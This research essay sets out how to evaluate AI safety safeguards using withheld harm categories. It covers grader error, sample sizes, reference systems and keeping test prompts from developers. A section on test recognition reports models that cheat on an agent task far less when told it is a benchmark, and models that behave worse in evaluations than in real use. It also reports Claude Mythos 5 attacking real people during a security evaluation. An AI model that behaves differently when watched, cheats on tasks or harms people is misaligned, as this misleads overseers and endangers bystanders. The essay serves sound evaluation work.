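All three entries did worse on the unknown materials with every scanner, by anywhere from less than one point to 19 points. Ghiani and colleagues call the size of the drop unpredictable because it depends on the material.

The one complete fingerprint device in the 2015 competition showed the opposite pattern, so withheld material is not always harder. The device accepted 11.09% of the replicas made from known recipes and 1% of those made from unknown ones, mainly because certain colours of Play-Doh, a known material, fooled it.

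From 2017 on, the organizers of the LivDet fingerprint competition tested only with replicas made from materials absent from the training images. *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series* (Micheletto, Orrù and colleagues, 2022) reports that the three best entries accepted an average of 6.9% of replicas in 2015, 5.0% in 2017, 4.8% in 2019 and 27.0% in 2021.

For two editions, hiding every material did not seem to hurt the entrants' results. This was partly because software improved as deep learning spread through the competition in those years. The materials were also less secret than they were supposed to be, since all three that the organizers hid in 2017 had appeared in earlier LivDet datasets, which are public. Some people's fingerprints also appeared in both the training and test images.

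In 2021 the organizers introduced a forging technique that copies the print a finger leaves on a smartphone screen, and supplied training images without any glue-like material. On replicas made the old way, the average error was still 17.1%. One mixture was tested in both 2019 and 2021 and was much harder to detect in 2021, when the training images contained nothing similar. The comparison is loose because the entries differed, and the 2021 entries also rejected fewer live fingers (1.1% against 4.2%), which suggests more lenient settings.

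Even so, the LivDet results agree with the experiments on guard models, in which protection carried over mainly to harms that resembled something in the training data. A hidden category that closely resembles a listed one tests little more than hidden prompts would.

### New attacks on computer networks

The drops were larger in the intrusion-detection evaluations that MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran in 1998 and 1999 for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The laboratory simulated the network traffic of an Air Force base and launched attacks on the simulated network. Participants received several weeks of traffic with the attacks labelled, then had to find the attacks in two weeks of unlabelled traffic, including kinds of attack absent from the labelled data.

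*Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, reports that how well systems detected new attacks in 1998 depended on the class of attack. The best systems detected new scans for weak points and new ways to gain administrator access from an ordinary account about as well as old ones, because the new attacks left similar traces. They detected fewer than 25% of the new attacks that disabled a service or broke in from outside, compared with roughly 80% of the old ones. The three best systems all missed the four attacks that the laboratory had invented.

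The laboratory put more new attacks into the 1999 test. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, reports that the best system in each class of attack, allowed at most ten false alarms a day, detected on average 72% of old attacks and 19% of new ones. The 19% figure comes from only 45 attacks, but a drop of 53 points is too large to be chance.

Participants then worked out why their systems had failed. Some systems had no rule for an attack, and others never examined the traffic in which it took place. For example, one attack exploited ARP, a protocol that matches network addresses to machines, and some systems did not monitor ARP. More examples of familiar attacks would not have revealed that gap.

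The attacks were slow to develop, with each one in the 1998 round taking between a week and a month. MIT Lincoln Laboratory later added the new attacks of 1999 to an online database, so evaluators can no longer assume they are unknown.

LivDet and the DARPA evaluations were closer to tests with hidden methods than to tests with hidden categories. Developers knew that their software had to reject fake fingers or detect intrusions, and only the methods of faking or intruding were secret. Scores could fall further on a hidden category, where the developer does not know which outcome to prevent.

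### Image classifiers and crash tests

Researchers in image recognition have tested the same idea without secrecy. An attacker can fool an image classifier by altering an image slightly, and most defences are tested on the same kind of alteration they were trained on. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, first released in 2019, Daniel Kang and colleagues tested defences against kinds of alteration absent from their training. A later version added eighteen new attacks and found that the usual measures of robustness do not capture how well a defence handles unforeseen attacks. The attacks are public, so the test depends on researchers choosing not to train on them.

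Crash testing offers a clear example of tuning to a published test. In 2012 the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety introduced a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Carmakers strengthened their designs and ratings improved. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all with good driver's-side ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson protected its passenger well enough for a good rating. Some manufacturers had reinforced only the driver's side.

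The drivers really were safer, but no number of further driver-side crashes would have revealed the weakness on the other side.

### Where candidate categories come from

Gaps between existing lists are the easiest source of hidden categories. In *AIR-BENCH 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a taxonomy of 314 specific risks in 45 broader categories, based on eight government regulations and 16 company policies. They checked three well-known benchmarks against the 45 categories. SALAD-Bench, which combines eight earlier benchmarks, covered 32 (71%), HEx-PHI covered 23 and HarmBench covered 12. The categories missing from all three included automated decision-making, non-consensual nudity, unfair market practices and deterring people from taking part in democracy.

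When the lists omit a category, models may also lack protection against it. Zeng and colleagues tested 22 models and found that most would decide whether someone was eligible for credit when asked, without warning against relying on the decision. This is weak evidence of poor generalization, however, because developers may never have considered such answers harmful.

AIR-Bench's list of 314 risks is public, but an evaluator can still keep secret which of them it will test. Such a test is meant to encourage developers to prepare for all 314.

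Lists drawn from policies and earlier benchmarks share blind spots. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* counted 170 benchmarks that test well-understood risks and 33 that search for new forms of anticipated risks. Another five covered problems that are well known in other fields but rarely treated as safety issues, such as unequal harm to vulnerable groups, and two looked for failures that nobody had foreseen. The review names weaknesses in tool use and errors in multistep reasoning as largely unexplored. Some failures appear only when several models interact, for example when they copy one another's choices. An evaluator could make any of these a hidden category, and a developer who had studied only lists of forbidden content would probably not have prepared for it.

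The review also found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks state the limits of their coverage, so an evaluator looking for gaps often has to work them out alone. A hidden category can surprise the developer, but it can only test for failures that the evaluator has thought of.

Incident reports help evaluators find categories to hide, because real systems fail in ways that no committee would have listed. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users and tried to manipulate them in ordinary conversations. Dorn and colleagues also suggest searching user forums for new uses and new kinds of harm. An incident shows that a harm is real, which helps if a developer later disputes the category. But developers read the same news, so reports that reach the evaluator privately, or that have had little coverage, are better sources of hidden categories.

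Evaluators can also ask experts, who may foresee a harm before anyone suffers it. Artificial Analysis, for example, developed its risk taxonomy with NVIDIA, Microsoft and 24 supporting organizations. The first version of its Safety Index covers only harms that are top concerns of industry partners and that almost everyone condemns. It leaves out bias, manipulation and other areas where the right answer is a matter of judgement. This kind of consultation tends to identify harms that developers have already prepared for. Several of the partners also develop models, so their suggestions could not stay secret from the companies under test.

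An evaluator looking for categories to keep hidden would do better to interview experts one at a time and ask which harms the public lists miss. If it collects many more suggestions than it needs, no single expert will know which ones it chose.

### Fair notice

Developers can object that a company should not lose marks for a harm the evaluator never named. A company that prepares for every item on the public list has done what the evaluator asked. With a secret category, it loses marks for failing to guess, while a rival that prepared for the same harm by luck may benefit. Secrecy also lets an evaluator pick a harm it knows a particular company handles badly. And because companies have different policies on harmful content, a company may have a defensible reason for the answers that lost it marks.

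One reply is that the evaluator should publish a general standard in advance and treat every hidden category as an application of it. The standard might prohibit a system from giving practical help to someone who clearly intends to hurt others, and from deceiving its users in ways that harm them. Developers would then know what is required of them without knowing which categories are tested. Manufacturers already have duties of this kind, since a court can hold them liable for a dangerous product even if no regulation described the defect.

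The reply works well where the standard leaves little room for argument. In LivDet, a replica of a finger counts as a fake whatever it is made of. Carmakers already knew that their cars carried passengers, so they could hardly complain that nobody had told them.

Intrusion detection needed more explanation. After the 1998 round, participants and others asked for a written security policy, and the laboratory supplied one in 1999. One of its rules was that certain files had to stay on their machines. Any way of taking them off therefore counted as an attack, including ways that participants had never seen.

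The laboratory also let participants declare which attacks their systems could detect, and it did not penalize them for missing others. This is fair to specialized products, but it rewards participants for declaring a narrow scope. One system, which examined files once a night, caught 15 of the 27 attacks in its declared scope, or 56%. Another caught 85 of 169, or 50%, so it scored lower despite detecting more than five times as many attacks. An evaluator who accepts declared scopes should publish each one next to the score.

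The case for such an exemption is weaker for general-purpose chatbots. Mariaccia and colleagues argue that these chatbots need protection against all potentially harmful content, including completely new kinds.

For chatbots, whether a hidden category makes a fair test depends on how clearly a standard covers it. A chatbot that pressures lonely users into buying things plainly breaks a rule against exploiting users, and few developers would defend it. Automated credit decisions are less clear, because a bank may have good reasons to ask for one, and a developer couldn't infer from a general rule about harm that the evaluator expects a refusal. AIR-Bench, for instance, gives full marks only for refusing and none for a detailed answer with an ethical disclaimer. Its category of disrupting social order is even less clear, because governments disagree about what it means. Of these three, only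 the manipulative chatbot would make a fair secret test, and the other two belong on a public list with definitions.

The wording of the standard has to be a compromise, because "Systems must not cause harm" covers every category but is too vague to guide developers, while a detailed standard reveals the categories. An evaluator can check the wording before the test by showing the standard and a sample of answers to independent readers who do not know the category. If those readers cannot agree on which answers break the standard, developers could not have known either, and the category should not count towards a grade.

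Even with a clear standard, results on a hidden category depend partly on luck, which matters more when a bad result has serious consequences. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published its 2016 passenger-side crash results as research and began issuing passenger-side ratings only the following year, once carmakers knew what to expect. Evaluators of AI systems can do the same by reporting a hidden category separately from the overall grade and grading it only after naming it. This answers most of the objection about luck, although developers will feel less pressure from a result that does not affect their grade. One hidden category is too small a sample to decide a licence or a large contract in any case.

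### Which part to hide

The table is organized by the claim an evaluator wants to make. The rows on wording and scoring rules cover the two parts of a test, other than its failure categories, that an evaluator can withhold.

| Claim | What to hide | Main cost | Wrong choice if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system handles new requests about listed harms | Prompts | About twice as many prompts | The concern is disguised requests or unlisted harms |
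| The safeguard responds to meaning and not only to familiar phrasing | Wording or language | Writers who know the language and culture | Nobody can confirm that the intent stayed the same |
| Protection holds against an attack the developer had not prepared for | Method | Skilled attackers, plus harmless requests in the same disguise | Users have no reason to attack, or the attack suits only one model |
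| Answers meet a standard the developer could not directly optimize for | Scoring rule | More disputes about grades | Developers need the rule to know what the evaluator expects |
| Safeguards cover some harms outside the list | Several categories | Definitions, graders and a general standard published in advance | People dispute the harm, or the buyer cares about one listed harm |

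## Building the withheld set and interpreting the gap

A low score on hidden categories may mean that the system's safeguards don't extend to unlisted harms, but the hidden prompts may also be harder than the published ones, or the grader may make more mistakes on an unfamiliar topic. Evaluators can largely rule out these last two explanations by building the two sets together, and can rule out some of what remains by testing a system that nobody tuned.

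### Writing both sets together

The evaluator asks the same people to write prompts for every category, with the same instructions on length, tone and imagined users, and then randomly chooses which categories to publish. The writers can't make the secret prompts trickier because they don't know which ones will stay secret. With enough categories, a system that wasn't tuned to the public set should score about equally on both sets, as it should on AILuminate's randomly divided prompts. But random selection may keep a serious harm off the public list. The evaluator can choose to always publish a category such as child sexual exploitation, but should then leave it out of the comparison.

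Most benchmarks have already published their lists of harms, so it is too late to draw the withheld categories from them. Their evaluators can instead ask the people who write prompts for a withheld category to also write new prompts for some of the listed harms. Suppose a system passes 98% of the old published prompts, 95% of the new prompts on listed harms and 84% of the prompts in withheld categories. Its score drops 3 points when only the prompts are new, and another 11 when the harms are new too.

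Young's test of guard models had no such middle step. Young also wrote all the new prompts alone, and acknowledges a possible bias towards attack styles that seemed likely to succeed. Most of the prompts share a professional framing, so they cover a narrower range than readers might expect from their number.

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, worked out how to match new questions to a test that is already public. They chose TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and wrote new questions for one of its categories without any help from language models. They advise basing each new question on one picked at random from the original. The new set then had to pass four checks:

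- Models whose training ended before TruthfulQA came out had to find both sets about equally hard.
- A classifier trained to tell the two sets apart had to do no better than guessing. It was right 53.7% of the time, against 50% for chance.
- The questions in the two sets had to be similar in meaning, as measured by a standard language-processing tool.
- People who saw two original questions and one new one had to be unable to pick out the new one. They succeeded 31.3% of the time, against 33.3% for chance.

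Haimes and colleagues tested 20 models, some of which scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones. The gap was 11.1 points for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. The larger gaps are more convincing because the check that the two sets were equally difficult was imprecise. Each of the three older models scored within 3.3 points of its public score on the new questions, but the margins of error ran up to 8 points, so the new questions could have been somewhat harder without the check detecting it.

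TruthfulQA tested many questions on a version of GPT-3 and discarded those the model answered correctly. That version is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the selection for a withheld set. An evaluator who filters published prompts through a model should therefore filter the withheld ones through the same model at the same time.

Most of these checks cannot work for a withheld category. Its prompts concern a different subject, so people and classifiers could easily tell them from the published ones, and Haimes and colleagues exclude tests of new domains from their method. Difficulty is the one property that an evaluator can still match. The evaluator can commission more prompts than it needs, run an untuned system on all of them several times, and choose prompts so that the system fails about as often in each set. Repeated runs matter because a system may fail a prompt once even if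 the prompt is not hard.

The evaluator then needs a different untuned system for the final comparison, because the selection process ensures that the system that guided it will show almost no gap. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, gives a similar warning in *Best Practice*, its July 2026 guide to automated tests of language models. The guide describes reporting results on the same data that guided adjustments as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It mainly covers tests of ability and leaves out safeguard testing, the construction of new tests and the interpretation of results, so its advice applies here only by extension.

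### Harmless requests on the same topics

A system that refuses everything passes every harmful prompt in both sets and shows no gap. Each category therefore needs harmless requests on the same topic and in similar vocabulary. For example, if the withheld category is manipulating users into spending money, one harmless request might be for an honest comparison of two phones, and a refusal would count as a failure.

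The harmless requests must also be secret. Young names XSTest and OR-Bench as existing tests of excessive refusal, but both are public, so developers can tune to them.

Suppose a system refuses 96% of harmful requests and 4% of harmless ones in the published categories, but 95% of harmful requests and 60% of harmless ones in the withheld categories. The gap on harmful requests alone is one percentage point. If the evaluator subtracts the harmless refusal rate from the harmful one, the system scores 92 on the published categories and 35 on the withheld ones. The system treats unfamiliar topics as dangerous without recognizing which requests are harmful. Evaluators should report both refusal rates, because a buyer may prefer an overcautious system to a permissive one and can't tell from the combined score which it is getting.

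### Checking the grader on new topics

A grader that works well on weapons and hate speech may not recognize manipulation. Let $p$ be the true violation rate, $s$ the share of violating answers that the grader catches, and $f$ the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly marks as violations. The evaluator then observes a rate of

$$q = sp + f(1-p)$$

Suppose the true violation rate is 5% in both sets. On the published categories, the grader catches 95% of violations and raises false alarms on 1% of acceptable answers, so the observed rate is 5.7%. On a new category, it catches 90% and raises false alarms on 6%, so the observed rate is 10.2%. This produces a gap of 4.5 points even though the system behaves equally well on both.

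Grader errors can also hide a gap. If the true violation rate in the new category is 10%, but the grader catches only half of the violations and flags 1% of acceptable answers, the observed rate is 5.9%, almost the same as on the published categories.

When the grader makes the same errors on both sets, the observed gap is simply the true gap multiplied by $s - f$. AILuminate's grader, with its high rate of false alarms, would then make every gap look a little smaller without creating one. The problem is a grader whose error rates differ between the sets. An evaluator who knows those rates can correct for them:

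$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

To learn the rates, people have to grade some of the answers too. The International Network recommends checking automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample and suggests using several graders and measuring how often they agree. For a benchmark with withheld categories, the sample has to include answers from each of those categories, since a grader that agrees with people on the published ones may not agree with them on a new topic.

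Estimating a false-alarm rate of about 5% to within two points takes around 460 acceptable answers. The catch rate is harder to measure. If 5% of answers are violations, a random sample of 460 contains about 23 of them, and a measured catch rate of 90% would have a margin of error of 12 points. The evaluator can add violating answers, for instance from a model without safeguards, but these blatant violations are easier to grade than borderline ones.

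The guide also mentions prediction-powered inference, which avoids estimating the two error rates separately. The automated grader labels every answer, people label a random sample, and the evaluator adjusts the overall rate by the average difference between the human and automated labels in that sample. The correction is more precise when the human sample is larger.

Automation can also influence the choice of categories, and the International Network warns that it favours whatever a machine can score easily. A poison recipe is easier to grade than a chatbot's slow manipulation of a user over fifty messages, but the manipulation may be the failure nobody prepared for.

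### How many prompts

An evaluator can calculate in advance how many prompts it needs to detect a gap of a given size. By convention, the test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and no more than a 5% chance of reporting one when there is none. For true violation rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each set then needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

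With rates of 5% and 10%, this gives $7.85 \times 0.1375 / 0.0025$, or about 430 prompts. *evalci* (2026) describes a free software library that does the same calculation and offers a simulation for prompts that are not independent.

| Violation rate, published | Violation rate, withheld | Prompts needed in each set |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 140 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 10% | 15% | 680 |
| 5% | 7% | 2,210 |
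| 1% | 2% | 2,320 |

Smaller gaps take more withheld prompts to detect, because the number required grows with the inverse square of the difference. A large published set reduces that number somewhat. With 12,000 published prompts, as in AILuminate, an evaluator needs about 290 withheld prompts to tell 5% from 10%. Harmless counterparts are additional and need a separate calculation.

The formula assumes that the prompts are unrelated. Ten rewordings of one request provide little more information than one prompt, and AdvBench contains many such near-duplicates. Running each prompt several times reduces the effect of a model's random variation, but it doesn't add new requests.

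Evaluators who compare many systems should also expect some gaps to appear by chance. If ten systems have no real gap and the evaluator tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. *evalci* applies standard corrections for this to all comparisons, including those a researcher might prefer not to report.

### Why the number of categories matters more

The 430 prompts are enough to compare listed harms with the particular harms in the withheld set. For a claim about unlisted harms in general, the number of categories matters more, and a fuller version of the earlier formula shows by how much. When violation rates vary between categories with a standard deviation of $\tau$, the average over $k$ categories with $n$ prompts each has a standard error of roughly

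$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{p(1-p)}{kn}}$$

More prompts reduce only the second term. The table assumes an average violation rate of 10% and a spread of 10 points between categories.

| Withheld categories | Prompts in each | Total prompts | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 400 | 1,600 | 5.1 |
| 16 | 25 | 400 | 2.9 |
| 16 | 100 | 1,600 | 2.6 |

Quadrupling the number of prompts in the same four categories reduces the estimate's error by about a tenth of a point, while spreading the original 400 prompts over 16 categories nearly halves it.

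A spread of 10 points is not extreme. Three categories with violation rates of 5% and one with 25% would produce it. In Islam and Surdeanu's experiment, the F1 scores on the four topics left out of training had a standard deviation of about 18 points. However, F1 is a different measure from violation rate, and four topics give only a rough estimate of the spread.

The usual margin of error doesn't account for any of this. With 400 prompts and a 10% violation rate, treating every prompt as independent gives a standard error of 1.5 points, less than a third of the figure in the table. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports differences of this size for some popular tests whose questions come in related groups, where accounting for the grouping more than tripled the standard error.

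With few categories, even the corrected standard error makes results look too certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the normal approximation fails on small or clustered test sets, and offers a Bayesian model in which each group of questions has its own success rate. The model's parameter $d$ is larger when those rates are more alike. If the rates average 10% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, $d = 8$. In that case, 400 prompts in four categories carry about as much information on unlisted harms as 33 unrelated prompts. Using 1,600 prompts in the same four categories raises that number only to 35.

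However, checking the grader on 16 categories requires more than 7,000 human judgements, at 460 per category. An evaluator who has the budget for only four categories should publish a separate result for each.

The average also depends on how much weight each category gets. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* points out that a 1% failure rate matters much more for a common kind of request than for a rare one, and recommends weighting results by how often each harm occurs in real use. That is the right way to estimate how much harm users will encounter. But reliable frequency data rarely exists for a harm that nobody has listed, so equal weights in both sets are easier to defend.

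### Comparing with an untuned system

Even well-matched sets can differ in difficulty. A reference system that nobody tuned to the published material provides an estimate of that difference. Suppose the system under test passes 98% of published prompts and 84% of withheld ones, a gap of 14 points. If the reference system passes 80% and 74%, its 6-point gap presumably reflects harder prompts or a stricter grader, which leaves 8 points of the first system's gap to explain.

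Subtracting percentage points can mislead when one system's pass rate is close to 100%. The tested system passes 98% of the published prompts, so harder prompts might have little effect on it, while the reference system barely handles many of its requests. Log-odds account for this difference. A 98% pass rate means 49 passes for every failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 49, or 3.89.

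| System | Published | Withheld | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 98% | 84% | 14 | 2.23 |
| Reference | 80% | 74% | 6 | 0.34 |
| Difference | | | 8 | 1.89 |

The reference's odds of passing fell from 4 to 2.85, a factor of 1.4. If the tested system's odds had fallen by the same factor, from 49 to about 35, it would have passed 97.2% of the withheld prompts. Measured in odds, harder prompts account for less than one of the 14 points, leaving about 13 that difficulty does not explain.

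The two scales can lead to opposite conclusions. A system that falls from 98% to 95% loses half as many percentage points as the reference, so it appears to generalize better. But its log-odds fall by 0.95, nearly three times as much as the reference's.

The right scale depends on what causes the difference. Log-odds fit if harder prompts lower every system's odds of passing by the same factor. This is also the assumption behind the simplest models in item response theory, the statistics of exam questions. Points fit better if the grader wrongly fails 6% of acceptable answers in the withheld set, since both systems would then lose five or six points despite their different starting scores. Checking the grader can show which explanation is more likely. The evaluator should report results on both scales and state before the test which one it will rely on, so that it cannot pick the more dramatic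 figure afterwards.

The adjusted gap is also less certain than a single score, because it combines four measurements. With 430 prompts in each set and independent errors, the 8-point gap has a 95% margin of error of nearly 7 points. An evaluator would need about 620 prompts per set for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The log-odds figure depends heavily on the tested system's nine or so failures on the published set. Using the same prompts for both systems helps, because a category that is hard for both lowers both scores, and the effect partly cancels out.

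A suitable reference model is hard to find. Haimes and colleagues used models older than the benchmark, which could not have learned from it. But old models are usually weaker, and theirs needed worked examples and several attempts per question to produce useful scores. An old chatbot with hardly any safeguards would fail most harmful prompts in both sets, so its results would show little about their difficulty. A recent open model has better safeguards, but its developer has probably read the published list of harms. The evaluator can also train one open model twice, once with the published material and once without, as Islam and Surdeanu did with their four topics. This produces a reference with a known training history, though it may not resemble a commercial system with several layers of filters.

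### Categories close to the published list

Even after difficulty and grading are controlled for, a gap still depends on how much the withheld categories differ from the published ones. Islam and Surdeanu conclude from their three good results that the guard learned general signs of unsafe content, but related topics in the training data could explain those results equally well.

Before the test, an evaluator can measure how close each withheld category is to the published ones. The evaluator gives people who do not know the study's purpose a sample of prompts from the withheld category and the published list, and asks them to choose the best-fitting category or "none". If they agree on a listed category for most of the prompts, the withheld category is close to that one, and a small gap is unsurprising. If they mostly choose "none", the category is new in substance. With a dozen or more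 withheld categories, the evaluator can check whether the gap grows with distance. Tuning to the list should produce that pattern, whereas a grader that is generally poor on new prompts should produce a gap at every distance.

### Models that recognize a test

Models increasingly notice that they are being tested, and may behave differently. The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, said that in 96% of the runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

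A model can suspect it is being tested without changing its behaviour. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, an automated judge concluded from the model's internal activity that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look safer or less safe.

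Two experiments measured the effect more directly and got different results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts AI agents to cheat, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work tentative, and the comparison covers only one deliberately obvious task.

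*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety evaluations and in similar real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Stating that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference, but stating what it was testing did. Stating the correct objective and stating an incorrect one moved the results substantially in opposite directions, and the gap between evaluation and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the objective wrongly. These results need not conflict with peralice's, because the models may respond differently and peralice's extra line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

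Hsu and Arnesen's result matters especially for withheld categories. A model that has seen many published safety tests can easily guess the purpose of a blunt question about nerve gas, but is more likely to misjudge the purpose of a conversation about a lonely user's spending. If it behaves worse when it guesses wrongly, the withheld set will show a gap even though the developer did no tuning. But Hsu and Arnesen studied agents on long tasks, and the effect may be weaker for single prompts to a chatbot.

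Recognition can also hide a gap. If a model spots the test in both sets and becomes more careful, it may do equally well on both, and much worse with real users. To estimate this effect, the evaluator can add a line like peralice's to a random half of the prompts in each set. If the line improves the results, awareness of a test affects the model's behaviour, and even the scores without the line may overstate its safety. If the line changes nothing, either awareness has no effect or the model already suspected a test. The second explanation would be hard to rule out if suspicion were as common as in the institute's test of Mythos 5.2.

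More realistic prompts reduce the underlying problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper, describes tests built from real conversations with a recently released system, with identifying details removed. Outside evaluators rarely have access to such conversations, so they would have to ask users to donate them or rely on writers who know how people talk to chatbots.

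Bad behaviour in a test still counts when the model believes the situation is artificial. During one of the UK institute's security evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that doing so would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure, even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. Safe behaviour is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test, because the model may be less cautious in ordinary use.

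### When the gap is zero

Equal scores on published and withheld material do not establish that a safeguard works on unlisted harms, because the sample may be too small to detect a gap. If a system has a violation rate of 5% on both sets, with 430 prompts in each, the margin of error allows a gap of almost three points in either direction, even before accounting for differences between categories. An evaluator who wants to claim "no meaningful gap" should decide in advance how large a gap to tolerate, and make the claim only if the whole margin of error falls within that limit.

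The prompts may also be too easy. If a system passes 99.9% of both sets, there is almost nothing to compare, so the withheld set has to include requests hard enough that good systems fail some of them. A weak system can also show almost no gap, as LlamaGuard-3-8B did on Young's harmful prompts.

Comparison with a reference system can reveal a gap even when the tested system scores the same on published and withheld prompts. Suppose the reference passes 80% of published prompts and 85% of withheld ones, so the withheld prompts are easier. If the tested system passes 90% of both, it did not gain from the easier prompts, which leaves a five-point gap to explain.

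A zero gap also doesn't prove that the developer did no tuning. Karne's fine-tuned guard improved on benchmarks outside its training data, so tuning on known material can provide real protection beyond that material. A buyer may not mind if the developer happened to prepare for the withheld harm, but the result then provides no evidence about the next unlisted harm.

To check that the test can detect tuning, the evaluator can train an open model heavily on only the published categories, then run both sets on it. If that model shows no gap, either the training also protected it against the withheld categories or those categories are too similar to the published ones. The evaluator should then write categories that are less similar and repeat the check before drawing any conclusion from a commercial system that shows no gap.

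## Running the test without showing it to the developer

Commercial chatbots run on their developers' servers, and outside evaluators normally reach them through an interface (API) that sends the developer every prompt as readable text. A single test can therefore give the developer a copy of everything the evaluator kept secret.

A withheld category is especially hard to keep secret. An employee who reads only a few of the requests can learn that the test covers manipulative selling, then write new training examples without keeping any of the originals. A developer would have to store the 12,000 hidden prompts to train on them directly.

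Safety prompts also stand out in a developer's traffic. MLCommons expects that sending thousands of them through ordinary access would trigger providers' abuse-detection systems. If staff review the flagged prompts, they will read part of the test.

Some evaluators already hold material back for this reason. The organizers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and kept the fully hidden set away from OpenAI's interface, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025). There is less evidence on how often prompts leak this way. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis that found strong signs of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models it examined, but those benchmarks were public.

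An evaluator can rely on a contract, use a testing channel the developer has approved, obtain the model's weights, or run the test in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents are encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read them.

| Remedy | Who can read the prompts | What the evaluator has to trust | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract or no-logging promise | Evaluator and developer | The developer's staff and every system that handles a request | An audit, a whistleblower, or a later model that does suspiciously well on the exposed prompts |
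| Approved channel | Evaluator and developer | The same, and that the channel leads to the ordinary product | The same, or different behaviour from an ordinary account |
| Weights handed over | Evaluator | Its own security, and that the weights are those of the product | Traces in the evaluator's own systems |
| Secure enclave | Evaluator, if the protection holds | The chip maker, the cloud company and the approved code | A failed check before the test, but perhaps nothing afterwards |

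### Contracts and no-logging promises

Under a no-logging agreement, the developer promises not to keep the evaluator's prompts after the model has answered. Google researchers Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that no-logging protocols and strict contracts "have long kept external test prompts confidential". Trask and colleagues, who include all three, warn that private prompts could still enter training data by accident. Both statements may be true, since a contract deters deliberate misuse but does little to stop an error log from saving prompts if someone forgets to turn it off.

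A contract also helps only if the evaluator can notice a breach. To check for one, the evaluator can divide a pool of prompts at random, send half through the interface and keep the other half back until the developer's next model comes out. The evaluator then runs both halves on the new model. If the model does clearly better on the half that the developer could have recorded, those prompts have probably leaked. By the earlier calculation, 430 prompts in each half would usually reveal a leak that cut the violation rate from 10% to 5%.

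Each such check uses up the reserved half. It would also miss a developer who learned what a withheld category was and wrote new examples of it to train on, because that training would improve results on both halves equally. To detect this, the evaluator would have to hold back whole categories.

An evaluator could also ask to search the developer's training data. In *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, demonstrates a way to do this. An outsider submits search code, the data's owner approves it, and the code runs on the private data and returns only the results. The demonstration looked for information on three biological agents, but the same procedure could look for leaked prompts. The evaluator would also need to hide the search terms, because a plain search would show the developer the text the evaluator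 wants to protect.

### Approved testing channels

MLCommons has direct agreements with providers that authorize it to submit its prompts. These agreements stop abuse detection from interrupting the test, but the developer still receives the text and knows which requests belong to a test. The test could also run, by design or by mistake, on a different model version or with different filters from the ones customers use. Bucknall and colleagues point out that developers may have a commercial reason to swap versions, since the version that does best in an audit may not be the one that sells best.

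The evaluator can look for such differences by sending a sample of practice prompts through an ordinary paid account and comparing the violation rates. A small test could use ordinary accounts throughout. A few hundred prompts spread over several weeks would attract less attention than thousands in one day, and the evaluator would be testing the same system the public gets. But the developer would still have the text of the prompts, and it might suspend the accounts or object that the evaluator had broken its terms of use.

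### Access to the weights

Evaluators of open-weight models, including guard models such as Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, can download the weights and run them on their own machines, so the prompts never reach the developer. Owners of proprietary models rarely agree to give evaluators the weights, because they are expensive to produce and a thief could copy them. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights in readable form to protect a benchmark.

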